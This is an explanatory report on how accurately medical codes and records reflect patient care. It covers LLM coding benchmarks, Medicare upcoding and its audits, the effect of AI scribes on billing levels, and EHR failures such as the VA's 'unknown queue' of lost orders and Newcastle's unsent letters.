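Most recent tests report an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's codes that are right with the share of the right codes that the model found. A score of 100 means the model's list matches the human coders' list exactly. Shing and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the 110 notes that both human teams had coded, and on hospital discharge summaries. Yock and colleagues used discharge summaries from the same hospital database, MIMIC-IV. One of their systems, CodeSeeker, takes a model through a fixed series of steps based on the guidelines for human coders. It comes from *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025). *LearnActCoder* (2026) includes results for GPT-5 on the same database. *Large language models as medical code selectors* tested models on the easier task of picking a code for a short phrase from a list of search results.

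| Source | Material | Model | Codes | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shing and colleagues | 110 outpatient notes | Claude Opus 4.8 | Diagnoses (ICD-10-CM) | 46–48; 66–70 with a description of the coders' habits |
| Shing and colleagues | 300 discharge summaries | Claude Opus 4.8 | Diagnoses (ICD-10-CM) | 49; 46 with the description |
| Yock and colleagues | 150 discharge summaries | Claude Opus 4.6 in CodeSeeker | Diagnoses (ICD-10-CM) | 61 for common codes, 48 for uncommon, 56 for rare |
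| Yock and colleagues | 153 discharge summaries | Claude Opus 4.6 in CodeSeeker | Injuries and their causes (ICD-10-CM) | 1–3 |
| Yock and colleagues | The same 153 | Claude Opus 4.6, free to choose its own steps | Injuries and their causes (ICD-10-CM) | 28–36 |
| *LearnActCoder* | 500 hospital records | GPT-5 | Diagnoses (ICD-10); procedures | 41; 13 |
| *Large language models as medical code selectors* | 437 short phrases | 33 models | Primary care (ICPC-2) | Above 80 for 28 models |

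On the 110 outpatient notes, the human teams' 73 percent agreement corresponds to an F1 score between 73 and 84. Claude Opus 4.8 therefore agreed with each team less than the teams agreed with each other, even after it received a description of the team's habits. But the description alone raised its score by about 20 points, so many of its apparent mistakes were differences in convention.

The scores on hospital records are also hard to interpret as error rates. The hospital's coders had the full record, while the models were given only the discharge summary. Some of the coded conditions do not appear in that text, as Yock and colleagues note, so no model could have found them.

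The injury results suggest more clearly that models miss codes because they never look for them. If a patient breaks a wrist by falling in the kitchen, the coder needs one code for the fracture, another for the fall and a third for the place. The rules call for the place code, but the note may not prompt the model to look for it. When the models could choose their own steps, they had never come across 66 to 86 percent of the codes they missed, depending on the type of code. Having the models check their own codes did little to prevent wrong ones. Of the wrong codes they submitted, 74 to 95 percent were ones they had already looked up and verified in the official list. Yock and colleagues caution that newer models may do better.

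Models trained on one hospital's records can score higher. Dai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM*, trained a small model on about 100,000 discharge summaries from a Taiwanese hospital, and it reached an F1 score of 78. In that test, the model read only the doctor's list of discharge diagnoses, so the doctor had already made the hardest choices. Scores also depend on the mix of patients. In *A Health Informatics System in the South Australian Public Health Network*, a coding program scored 71 across all hospital stays, but only 58 without routine dialysis sessions.

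Trials of coders working with such tools show clearer gains in speed than in accuracy. In a 13-week trial by Dai and colleagues, ten certified coders worked faster with AI help and stayed as accurate. Chomutare and colleagues had 15 participants code 20 notes each, half of them with suggestions. The suggestions cut the median time for long notes by 46 percent. Accuracy rose from 62 to 67 percent on long notes and from 60 to 70 percent on short ones, but these gains could be due to chance in so small a trial. Even with help, the participants disagreed with the reference codes on about a third of the notes, though a single senior coder had set most of those codes.

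Software can also find conditions that people miss. *AI vs Human Coding in DRG Severity*, by Heirman, Kolh and Ittoo, compared a commercial coding program with human coders on 18,515 stays at a Belgian hospital. The two produced the same payment group for 56 percent of the stays. Professional coders then reviewed 2,563 stays that the program had rated as more severe and found that many of its extra diagnoses were valid. They did not review the stays that it had rated as less severe, so the study gives much more evidence of what people missed than of what the program missed.

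A hospital that cannot check every record might have people review only those where the coding program's confidence is lowest. Chen and colleagues simulated this with an older neural network, assuming that reviewers would correct every error they saw. Reviewing the least certain fifth of records raised the F1 score from 59 to 68, the same gain as reviewing a fifth chosen at random.

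## Upcoding and the audits meant to find it

Coders' honest mistakes raise some payments and lower others, and in the 1988 Medicare records these effects nearly canceled out. But hospitals and insurers earn more when the mistakes skew toward higher payments. Upcoding is coding that raises a payment above what the patient's condition or care supports, whether or not anyone intends it.

Other definitions of upcoding are in use, which explains some of the disagreement about how common it is. Dowd (2025), in *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding*, quotes one from the RAND Corporation that compares the code with the one the patient would have received "if payment were unrelated to complexity". By that definition, a hospital that records a real complication only because it raises the payment is upcoding. Dowd also cites an author who counts a code as upcoding only if it is for something more severe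 than the provider diagnosed or did. Estimates of the cost to traditional Medicare vary widely, and Joiner, Lin and Pantano (2024), in *Upcoding in medicare*, attribute part of the variation to differences in method.

### How a higher code raises the payment

Suppose an X-ray confirms Mrs. Keller's pneumonia and she spends four days in the hospital. Medicare has three payment groups for ordinary pneumonia, and the secondary diagnoses on the claim decide among them. With invented round figures, and a rate of $7,000 for a stay with a weight of 1, her claim could come out in three ways:

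| Secondary diagnoses on the claim | Weight | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| None that affects the group | 0.7 | $4,900 |
| A complication | 0.9 | $6,300 |
| A major complication, such as acute respiratory failure | 1.3 | $9,100 |

A doctor who gave a patient oxygen for a few hours might write "low oxygen" or "acute respiratory failure" in her record. The second diagnosis adds $4,200 to her bill, although her care is the same. If her oxygen level was close to the threshold for respiratory failure, two careful doctors could choose different terms.

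For an office visit, billing one level higher adds much less. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, a study by a health-care analytics company, gives $10 to $40 as an example. But a doctor who bills one level higher for 300 visits a year, at an extra $30 per visit, takes in an extra $9,000.

Medicare also pays private insurers to cover people who choose a Medicare Advantage plan over the traditional program. The insurer receives a fixed sum for each member, multiplied by a risk score that rises with the member's diagnoses. If the sum is $12,000 a year and a heart failure code adds 0.3 to Mrs. Keller's score, her insurer receives $3,600 more that year, whatever care she gets. Her doctor gains only if the insurer's contract shares the money (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025, *Policy brief*). Insurers therefore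 look for diagnoses themselves by sending staff to members' homes and searching charts, and both practices raise risk scores.

### Finding upcoding without reading charts

Economists detect upcoding by looking for shifts toward higher-paying codes that changes in patients' health don't explain. *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, by Silverman and Skinner (final version 2004), examined pneumonia billing. It tracked the share of patients with lung infections who were placed in the most expensive payment group, which brought a hospital about $2,000 more per patient. Between 1989 and 1996, that share rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that remained nonprofit, 23 points at those that remained for-profit, and 37 points at those that converted to for-profit ownership.

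A change in a hospital's ownership does not make a patient's pneumonia worse. Sicker patients might have moved to for-profit hospitals over those years, but that would not explain why the share of pneumonia cases coded as severe fell after 1996, when the industry faced lawsuits and bad publicity. But the fall does not show how many of the earlier codes were false, because hospital staff who fear legal trouble may also stop reporting severe cases that are real.

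A change in Medicare's rules gave Leemore Dafny a cleaner test. Many diagnoses had two payment groups, and patients qualified for the better-paid one if they had complications or were old enough. In 1988 Medicare dropped the age rule and recalculated the prices. According to *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements*, NBER's summary of the research, prices rose by 11 percent on average for groups with complications and fell by 6 percent for those without. The gap widened more for some diagnoses than for others, so Dafny could compare them, using a fifth of all Medicare hospital stays from 1985 to 1991.

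Dafny (2005), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, found that hospitals moved patients into the diagnosis groups whose prices had risen most, and collected an estimated $330 million to $425 million a year in extra payments. For-profit hospitals responded most strongly. The study found little evidence that hospitals admitted more patients with these diagnoses or treated them more intensively. If complications had really become more common, treatment should have changed too.

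This seems to conflict with the Inspector General's chart review of patients discharged in 1988, which found almost as many errors against the hospitals as in their favor. Both results can be right. Dafny's estimate is less than 1 percent of the $52 billion that Medicare was paying hospitals, and a sample of 2,451 charts could easily miss a shift that small. Also, a hospital that starts coding real complications it used to leave out will earn more without making any error that a chart reviewer could find.

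The financial reward for upcoding also affected who ran hospitals. Dafny and Dranove (2006) calculated in *Regulatory Exploitation and the Market for Corporate Control* that upcoding after the 1988 change could raise a hospital's operating margin by five percentage points or more. Hospitals with the most unused "room to upcode" were more likely to replace their managers with a for-profit team.

Upcoding by private Medicare plans is hard to measure because their members may be healthier or sicker than people in traditional Medicare. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, avoided this problem by looking at whole counties. Suppose a tenth of a county's Medicare patients switch to private plans and nobody's health changes. The county's average risk score stays the same if private insurers record diagnoses as traditional Medicare does, but rises by 1 percent if their coding makes scores 10 percent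 higher. They compared counties where private enrollment grew at different speeds, and estimated that private plans gave their members scores 6 to 16 percent higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare.

That measures the difference between two systems, and either could be further from the truth. Diagnoses do not affect most payments to doctors in traditional Medicare, so doctors there have little reason to list every chronic disease. Some of the difference may therefore be undercoding in the traditional program.

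More recent estimates are larger in dollars but have the same weakness. Statistics on claims can show that payment influenced coding, but not which codes are false. *Diagnosis-Related Group Payment Systems and Hospital Efficiency, Quality, and Coding Behavior*, a 2026 review, describes work by Crespin and colleagues on 37.9 million hospital stays in five states. They attributed up to two-thirds of the growth in the most intensive category of stays to coding rather than to sicker patients, at a cost of $14.6 billion in 2019. *Too Sick to be True?* compares the codes of the same patients over time and finds that nursing facilities, especially for-profit ones, coded more intensively after a change in how Medicare pays them. It acknowledges that some of the new codes may be more accurate than the old ones.

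### Whether electronic records made it worse

Adler-Milstein and Jha (2014) found in *No Evidence Found That Hospitals Are Using New Electronic Health Records to Increase Medicare Reimbursements* that Medicare billing grew at about the same rate in hospitals that had recently adopted an EHR as in similar hospitals that had not. It had been reasonable to expect EHRs to increase upcoding, because templates, copied text and on-screen reminders about missing diagnoses all make it easier to justify a higher code.

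Other researchers did find an effect. In *Does Health IT Adoption Lead to Better Information or Worse Incentives?*, Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin (2016) studied a 2007 reform that changed both the financial reward for detailed coding and the work it required. After the reform, hospitals with EHRs reported greater severity for medical patients, relative to surgical patients. If hospitals were inflating bills, severity should have risen more where the reward was larger, but it did not. The researchers concluded that EHRs had made complete coding easier, which could cost Medicare about $690 million a year. In *Do Electronic Health Record Systems Increase Medicare Reimbursements?*, Ganju, Atasoy and Pavlou (2022) found that reported complexity rose after hospitals adopted electronic order entry, and that Medicare's recovery audits limited the increase.

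These results conflict less than their titles do. An average across all of a hospital's patients can stay flat while severity rises for one group. Recent adopters may not yet have learned to use the system for billing, and auditors may have discouraged those who had. On this evidence, EHRs probably raised reported severity in some places, and at least part of the increase came from recording things that were true.

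### What the auditors compare

An auditor normally checks a code against the medical record. That comparison can go wrong in two ways.

| | The record supports the code | The record does not support the code |
|---|---|---|
| **The patient has the condition** | A correct claim | Real diabetes that no note from that year mentions |
| **The patient does not have it** | A copied "PE" that a coder turns into a past lung clot | A code with nothing behind it |

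The auditor can tell the two columns apart but not the two rows. A diagnosis may be unsupported and true, or supported and false.

Medicare's broadest audit produces its improper payment rate. According to CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)*, reviewers request the records for a statistical sample of traditional Medicare claims every year and check whether each payment met the program's rules. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the rate at 6.55 percent, or $28.83 billion, down from 7.66 percent the year before.

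CMS says this number does not measure fraud, though reporters and politicians often treat it that way. It includes underpayments, and across the agency's programs most improper payments are ones where the reviewer lacked the documents to decide. Reviewers count the payment for a real visit as improper if the record is missing, but they accept a complete record even if the examination it describes was invented. The rate could therefore be higher or lower than the share of payments based on false entries. Medicare also will not collect the $28.83 billion, because it recovers overpayments only on the claims in the sample.

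The Inspector General looked more closely at visit codes in a 2014 report. Professional coders read the records for a sample of visits from 2010 and found the wrong code on 42 percent of claims. About 26 percent of claims were coded too high and 15 percent too low. Documentation was missing or inadequate for 19 percent. The Inspector General estimated that Medicare had wrongly paid $6.7 billion, or 21 percent of its spending on such visits. That estimate may have been too low, because under the 2010 rules a false examination from a template could make an inflated code look correct.

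Recovery auditors bring back more money. These private contractors keep a percentage of what they recover, so they search for claims that look overpaid instead of drawing a random sample. In fiscal 2013 they collected about $3.65 billion for Medicare and returned about $100 million to providers it had underpaid. Many disputes concerned short hospital stays that the auditors thought should have been outpatient care. The diagnosis codes on those claims may have been accurate. Medicare later restricted reviews of short stays, and collections fell.

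Private Medicare plans face a different audit. CMS selects some of an insurer's members, and the insurer must produce a record to support each diagnosis that raised their risk scores. Based on a similar check of a national sample, CMS reports an improper payment rate of 6.09 percent, or $23.67 billion, for these plans for fiscal 2025. Most of that amount involved diagnoses that the insurers' documents did not support. An insurer can pass this audit and still have the high scores that Geruso and Layton measured, because a home visit produces a record of the diagnosis even if nobody ever treats the condition.

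How much money CMS can recover depends on whether it may extrapolate from the audited sample to the whole plan. If auditors find that 5 percent of the payments for a sample of members were wrong, CMS can take back only those payments or, by extrapolating, 5 percent of the payments for the whole plan. A 2023 rule allowed extrapolation for payments from 2018 onward, and CMS expected to recover $4.7 billion over ten years as a result. Insurers objected that traditional Medicare's own data, which CMS uses to set the value of each diagnosis, also contain unsupported codes, so an audit of private plans should allow for a normal level of error. A federal court in Texas struck down the rule in September 2025 because of how CMS had adopted it. The government appealed, and the case was still open at the end of 2025.

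Whistleblowers may have evidence of intent that is not in any chart, such as an email in which a manager told doctors to add diagnoses. Under the False Claims Act, they can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the recovery, usually 15 to 30 percent. Because these suits depend on individual employees knowing about the practice and being brave enough to report it, they do not show how common it is. The Justice Department counted $1.67 billion in health-care settlements and judgments under the act in fiscal 2024, but that total also includes kickbacks and other schemes. Trilliant Health mentions that Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million over allegations of fraudulent coding, but such a settlement does not establish how many of the disputed codes were false.

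All these audits start from a payment, so they are poorly suited to finding an illness that nobody coded. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky write that undercoding is common because busy clinicians leave out long-standing conditions or understate how hard a decision was. Trilliant Health adds that some may bill low for fear of the False Claims Act. Hospitals and private plans do search for missing diagnoses, but mainly those that would bring in more money, so a disease that affects nobody's payment can stay uncoded for years.

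### AI scribes and billing tools

An AI scribe can record every symptom and chronic disease that comes up in a visit, and some products also suggest billing codes. Coded intensity has risen at places that use these tools, but the size of the reported increase depends heavily on who measured it.

The study with the best comparison comes from the University of California, San Francisco, and Adler-Milstein is a co-author. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,565 physicians and compared how billing changed for the 698 who adopted a scribe and for those who did not. It measured billing in relative value units, which Medicare uses to price services. Adopters billed 1.81 more units a week than other physicians, worth $3,044 a year at Medicare rates, and insurers did not deny more of their claims.

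Higher codes probably explain less than half of that gain. Adopters billed 0.04 more units per visit, and the physicians averaged roughly ten visits a week, which comes to about 0.4 units a week. The rest is consistent with the 0.8 extra visits a week that adopters also recorded. Physicians chose whether to use a scribe, so those who did may have differed in other ways. Holmgren and colleagues also say they cannot tell accurate coding from upcoding.

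Most of the 2026 debate uses a much larger figure. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), an account of a January workshop with insurers, hospitals and technology companies, describes a health system where level 4 visits by established patients rose by 7 percent and level 5 visits by 5 percent after it introduced a scribe. Revenue rose by $1,004 per provider per month, about four times the San Francisco estimate. The institute's source is a study by the research firm KLAS, hosted on the website of Suki, the company that sells the scribe. HIT Consultant identifies the health system as McLeod Health. Vendors have an incentive to publicize the customers whose revenue rose most, so this one system's result doesn't show what usually happens.

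In October 2026 the institute published a longer report, *Driving Adoption of High-Value AI in Healthcare*. According to *PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste* (Pennic, 2026), the report warns that when insurers pay for each service, administrative AI speeds up wasteful processes and increases billing instead of lowering costs. Pennic's article and *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) both repeat the $1,004 figure, which comes from one health system.

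Trilliant Health studied six large health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and 12 to 20 points for new ones. The study had no comparison group, and much of the period came before scribes were widespread. The rules for choosing a level also changed in 2021. In physicians' offices generally, the share of visits billed as 99214, the second-highest level for established patients, rose from 38.5 to 45.0 percent between 2018 and 2023, so a good part of the increase might have happened without scribes.

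Trilliant Health argues that fraud is an unlikely explanation because it would take a conspiracy among unrelated hospitals or their vendors. But codes can rise without a conspiracy if many vendors sell to customers who want more revenue. Each vendor can tune its product toward higher codes without consulting the others, and doctors need not intend to upcode.

Insurers have looked for diagnoses that rise without any matching treatment. Analysts for the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents a large group of insurers, examined tens of thousands of maternity admissions. *BCBS study* (Becker's) reports that diagnoses of anemia from blood loss surged at some hospitals while treatment did not keep pace. HFMA (2026), a membership organization for health-care finance professionals, gives the association's estimate of the total cost of AI-enabled coding as $2.3 billion over three years.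 Razia Hashmi, an executive at the association, said in *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs* that the patterns "point to AI‑enabled coding". She is inferring the use of AI from the codes, and hospitals could produce the same pattern by hiring more coders.

A second analysis, released in September, reported an added cost of $942 million to the association's member plans (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). About 70 percent of it came from secondary diagnoses that moved patients into higher-paying groups, according to the news item *BCBSA* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The association noted that software can derive some of these diagnoses from a single laboratory value. The American Hospital Association replied that the analysis lacked context, and its *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls insurers'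 accusations of inappropriate coding "unsubstantiated".

The anemia figures are consistent with both sides' accounts. A woman whose blood count falls after giving birth may have real but mild anemia that needs only iron tablets or another test. Her doctor might once have left it out of the record, but software that reads the laboratory results would now find it. The diagnosis would be correct, but it would put her in a payment group meant for patients who cost more to treat, even though her care did not cost more. Insurers think the hospital has inflated the bill, while the hospital thinks it has finally coded the patient correctly.

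The Peterson Health Technology Institute warns that more intensive coding would raise costs "even if accurate". Medicare and private insurers set their prices when doctors left a lot out of their notes, so fuller notes at the old prices raise spending for the same care. Workshop participants generally favored lowering prices to compensate. The institute also suggests requiring hospitals to disclose when AI helped choose a code.

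Some insurers have begun lowering billing codes without reading the charts. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky report that in October 2025 Cigna began cutting many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one. An automatic cut corrects inflated codes but also makes accurate ones wrong. According to the Peterson Health Technology Institute, it may also affect doctors who never used a scribe, many of them in small or rural practices. Several insurers have paused or withdrawn such policies under pressure from doctors and state regulators, and legislators in Missouri and Indiana have introduced bills to restrict them.

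Claims data alone cannot show whether the tools capture real work or inflate it. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, concluded in 2026 that the accuracy of these tools may be hard to verify and that their effect on spending is uncertain. Comparing diagnoses that raise payment with diagnoses that don't affect it could provide better evidence. A scribe that only records more of what is said should add both kinds equally readily. If the profitable diagnoses rise faster, as coding shifted with prices in Dafny's study, somebody has probably steered the tool or its users toward revenue.

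Recordings would provide a more direct test. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky propose random audits that compare the audio of a visit with the signed note. Coders could also assign a level from the recording alone, without knowing what the clinic billed or whether the doctor used a scribe. If the older bills were too low and the newer ones about right, the hospitals' explanation would hold. The study would also have to record visits without a scribe, because clinics have no audio of the visits that doctors used to write up by hand. It would work best if doctors got the tool in random order.

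## Orders, letters and entries that went to the wrong place

An audit that starts from a bill will never find care that a doctor ordered but nobody gave, because nobody billed for it. The order may be correct in every detail, but the record falsely shows it as placed, although it never reached anyone who could act on it.

### The unknown queue

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals for military veterans. On October 24, 2020, its medical center in Spokane, Washington, became the first to switch to a new EHR made by Cerner. The VA Office of Inspector General's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022) describes how thousands of orders then went missing.

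Clinicians ordering care in the new system had to pick a location from a drop-down list. The software linked each kind of order to the locations that could carry it out, but the list also included locations without that link. Suppose Mrs. Keller's doctor wanted to see her again in a month, so he ordered a follow-up appointment and chose a clinic from the list. If that clinic was linked to the order, a scheduler would see the request and call her. If it wasn't, the system would still accept the doctor's signature and show the order as successfully placed, then move it to a holding list called the unknown queue. The doctor would get no warning, and no scheduler would know about the order.

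Cerner designed the queue to catch orders that the software could not deliver, so that staff could correct them, but the clinicians in Spokane did not know it existed. A VA leader compared the arrangement to a post office that hides undeliverable mail behind a bush instead of returning it. Even after the clinicians found out, they depended on a Cerner employee to send a daily list of the queue's contents, because the VA could not produce one itself until March 2022.

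Patients noticed first, and some asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. On October 28, four days after the launch, a radiology technician filed the first trouble ticket about lost orders. The next day Cerner's service desk found more than 2,000 lost orders. They dated from the changeover, when staff had to re-enter radiology orders from the old system by hand.

From October 2020 through June 2021, the system failed to deliver 11,043 orders, of which 8,531 were for radiology and 2,512 for other services, such as appointments, heart tracings and referrals. In June 2021 a VA leader proposed removing the unlinked locations from the list, and Cerner finished removing them in September. Clinicians did not get warnings about unlinked locations until February 2022, sixteen months after the first ticket.

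Other Cerner customers had described trouble with the queue on a user forum as early as 2014. Accounts differ on whether Cerner told the VA about the queue before the launch. Cerner produced a document saying that a VA leader had approved the queue in January 2020, and the VA's deputy secretary, Donald Remy, cited meeting minutes and a workshop. But when speaking to the inspectors, that leader denied knowing about the queue before the launch, and a Cerner vice president was not aware that anyone had notified the VA.

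### What happened to the patients

In June 2021 the VA began reviewing how the lost orders had affected patients. Its reviewers made 1,286 assessments, covering orders from 273 clinicians, and identified 149 adverse events.

| Level of harm | VA definition | Events | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | A permanent decrease in the body's functioning, disfigurement, or a need for surgery or inpatient care | 2 | A homeless veteran at risk of suicide got no follow-up appointment, later called a crisis line with a plan to kill himself, and entered a psychiatric ward |
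| Moderate | A longer hospital stay or a higher level of care | 52 | A veteran with swollen legs never got compression stockings and needed urgent care |
| Minor | No injury, longer stay or higher level of care | 95 | A veteran with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for an appointment |

"Minor" may be too mild a word for the last case. When a new doctor saw this patient in April 2022, the diabetes was still uncontrolled and had led to a new diagnosis of chronic kidney disease. Diabetes usually takes years to damage the kidneys, so the missed appointment may have made little difference, but the chart is not enough to tell.

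The 149 events amount to 12 percent of the assessments. That share does not necessarily apply to all 11,000 orders, because nothing in the inspectors' account suggests that the VA picked the 1,286 at random. The inspectors also relied on the VA's data without verifying them. The VA's safety staff rated the risk from the queue as major, frequent and "very difficult to detect".

Remy objected that the radiology orders did not belong in the 11,000. Most VA hospitals do not let clinicians schedule imaging, and Remy said these orders were walk-in examinations that clinicians had entered by mistake. The inspectors replied that radiology staff had to deal with all of them. Some radiology staff could also see their department's stray orders in a "virtual room" that a technician had discovered in the software. The 11,000 is therefore a fair count of stray orders but a poor measure of how much care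 patients missed. Some patients probably had their X-rays on time, though those who asked about unscheduled scans evidently did not.

### Twenty-eight orders or 522

On June 23, 2022, the head of the VA office in charge of the new EHR met the inspectors to discuss their draft report. The official said that the work on the queue was complete and that it held 28 orders on average. The inspectors had run a report on the queue themselves that morning and counted 522.

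The two figures cover different hospitals. The inspectors counted orders at all six VA medical centers that used the system. In a written reply dated July 6, Remy gave 28 as the average for Spokane alone in May 2022 and said Spokane had only 5 orders in the queue on the day of the meeting. Spokane had averaged 1,221 in December 2020, so its staff had clearly learned to empty the queue. The official had judged the whole program by Spokane, the hospital with the most practice, but if both counts are right, 517 of the 522 orders were at the other five hospitals.

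A month later, in *Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case*, Case (2022) told a House subcommittee that leaders at Cerner, by then owned by Oracle, had confirmed that the software needed further updates.

### Whether the old system was any better

VistA, the VA's previous EHR, displayed an alert and refused the signature if a clinician entered an invalid order. The clinician could then fix the mistake right away, whereas in the new system it became a silent error.

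Remy asked for a baseline comparison that would show how many orders had gone unfilled under VistA, how staff had managed them and how much work that took. The inspectors rejected the request. They thought the issue was the new system's safety, and pointed out that VistA did not send signed but faulty orders to a queue.

The inspectors were right about this particular failure, but one of their own cases shows that a valid order can also sit on a scheduler's list. The veteran with swollen legs asked for new stockings in late September 2020. Nobody had scheduled the fitting when the hospital changed systems about four weeks later, so staff had to enter the order again in December, and that second order went to the unknown queue. A few weeks' wait is much less serious than a lost order, but VistA had its own delays, and the inspectors did not measure them. Without that baseline, the 149 events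 show that the queue hurt people, but not whether veterans missed more care overall than before.

Remy also blamed unfilled orders mainly on human error, such as typing mistakes. But the software should not have offered the wrong locations that clinicians chose. The case for keeping the queue itself is stronger. When a VA leader asked hospital heads in the Pacific Northwest about abolishing it, they emphatically refused, because they had found that it made care safer once they knew how to use it.

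The VA's corrupted drug identifiers were a separate problem, in which data reached the other system but pointed to the wrong drug.

### The same queue in military hospitals

The Defense Department's hospitals use the same Cerner software as the VA, and after the VA report the department's inspector general looked for the same problem. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Controls over the Processing of Patient Orders* (2025) counted 347,918 scheduling requests that had gone to the unknown queue between January 2021 and December 2023. The Defense Health Agency, which runs the hospitals, did not require anyone to check these requests, and its chief health informatics officer did not believe they affected patients' care. Clinicians at the two hospitals the auditors visited had never heard of the queue.

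The auditors reviewed patients' records for a random sample of 110 of the 2,676 requests from those two hospitals. The patients had received the care in 93 cases, and patients or staff had canceled the request in another 13, so the auditors found no missed care in 106 of the 110. They could not verify the other four, because clinicians had referred those patients to outside facilities and the records contained no results.

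Clinicians attributed this good result to the military's system, which keeps the order in the patient's chart even when the request to schedule the test goes astray. If the patient calls to ask about the test, staff can still find the order.

This is reassuring, but the audit established only whether patients got their care and did not report how long they waited. It would have counted the veteran who waited 14 months for a diabetes appointment as having received care. This may explain why the two investigations seem to disagree. The VA's reviewers counted the effects of delay as harm, while the military's auditors looked for care that never happened. The reasons for the 13 cancellations also included patients failing to schedule the appointment, which may happen because nobody called them.

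The results may not hold for other military hospitals. The Defense Health Agency had recommended one of the two hospitals examined and could not confirm that its data on the queue were complete, so the auditors did not project their findings beyond the sample. The sample was also small. If 1 in 100 requests had led to missed care, a random sample of 110 would have had about a one-in-three chance of including no such case. Across the whole queue, that rate would mean nearly 3,500 requests that led to missed care.

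The auditors wanted the agency to review the queue at least every quarter and to warn clinicians before an order went to the wrong place. The agency offered to retrain hospital staff and look into a warning, but it would still let clinicians sign the faulty order so that patients would get their tests on time. The auditors considered this inadequate, and both recommendations were unresolved when they published the audit in July 2025. The agency's concern is reasonable, because blocking an order can delay a test while the clinician looks for the right location. But letting the order through is safe only if the clinician later gets confirmation that it arrived.

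### Orders for the wrong patient

An order can also reach the right department for the wrong person. Ash had seen clinicians catch themselves doing this at least once an hour. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) counted such moments from EHR data with a measure called retract-and-reorder. It finds cases where a clinician places an order for one patient, cancels it within ten minutes, and places it for a different patient within another ten minutes. For example, a doctor might order a blood thinner, see the wrong name at the top of the screen, cancel the order and place it again for the patient in the next bed.

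To test the measure, the researchers phoned clinicians soon after the event. Of 223 sequences, 170 (76 percent) were orders for the wrong patient. The rest were false alarms, which could occur when a clinician cancelled a duplicate order and then ordered the same thing for the next patient. Applying the measure to four hospitals' records from 2009, the researchers estimated 5,246 wrong-patient orders that year, or about 14 a day.

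A randomized trial tested two safeguards with 4,028 clinicians over about 900,000 ordering sessions. An alert that asked clinicians to verify the patient's identity cut the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16 percent. Making clinicians re-enter the patient's identification cut the odds by 40 percent.

A later paper from the same group, *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026), reports 11,537 wrong-patient events among 21.4 million orders at a large health system in 2018, or about one in every 1,900 orders. In the phone interviews, interruptions accounted for 81 percent of the errors. Clicking on the neighboring name in a list, the common explanation from earlier focus groups and surveys, accounted for only 11 percent.

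A second trial tested the advice that clinicians should have only one patient's record open at a time. Among 3,356 clinicians, those limited to one record made wrong-patient errors as often as those who could open four. However, the clinicians who could open four usually placed their orders with only one open, which weakens the result.

*Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023), a review of 15 papers, found that retract-and-reorder is among the most common automated methods for finding wrong-patient orders. It counts cases in which the same clinician cancels an order within ten minutes and then places it again for another patient, so it detects only errors that the clinician noticed. If a doctor orders a blood thinner for the wrong patient and never notices, the drug stays on that patient's list and the data show an ordinary order.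 The measure also misses errors that the clinician notices after ten minutes and those that a nurse or pharmacist stops.

A high count of retract-and-reorder events can therefore be a good sign. If two hospitals make equally many wrong-patient orders, the one whose doctors catch more of their mistakes will have a higher count, so the measure is a poor way to rank hospitals. It works better in a randomized trial, where the groups are probably about equally likely to notice their mistakes.

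Spector and colleagues justify using caught errors by arguing that they have the same causes as errors that reach patients and are up to 100 times as common. If so, the 11,537 events would imply at least 115 orders that reached the wrong patient in one year at one health system. The true number could be much higher, and it can't be determined from the ordering data.

Clinicians also put notes and laboratory results in the wrong chart, according to PSNet's summary of the study by Adelman and colleagues. A search of orders will not find those entries, and they can stay in the chart for years, as one woman's cesarean section did in her husband's record.

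### Letters that waited for a signature

In Britain, hospitals write to a patient's family doctor, or GP, to explain what they found and what should happen next. In September 2023, Newcastle Hospitals, a public hospital group in the north of England, discovered letters in its EHR that it might never have sent. BBC News' *Newcastle Hospitals says computer error lost patient letters* reported 24,000 such letters, the oldest from 2018. Most explained what should happen after a patient's discharge, and many others came from specialist clinics.

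At Newcastle, one member of staff drafted a letter and a second clinician had to sign it. Before signing, the second clinician had to change their status in the software to "signing clinician". If they didn't, the letter went to a folder that few staff knew about and stayed there.

After the health regulator, the Care Quality Commission, made a routine inspection in the summer of 2023, staff raised concerns about delays in sending correspondence. Those concerns led the regulator to write to the hospital group, which then checked the records of all its senior doctors and found that most had unsent letters. A source at the hospitals told the BBC that senior doctors had complained for years that the record system was slow and hard to use.

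An earlier inspection had not prompted a search for the letters. In May 2019, when the letters were already accumulating, the Care Quality Commission rated the hospitals' leadership and the effectiveness of their care as outstanding, according to its report *The Newcastle upon Tyne Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust* (2024).

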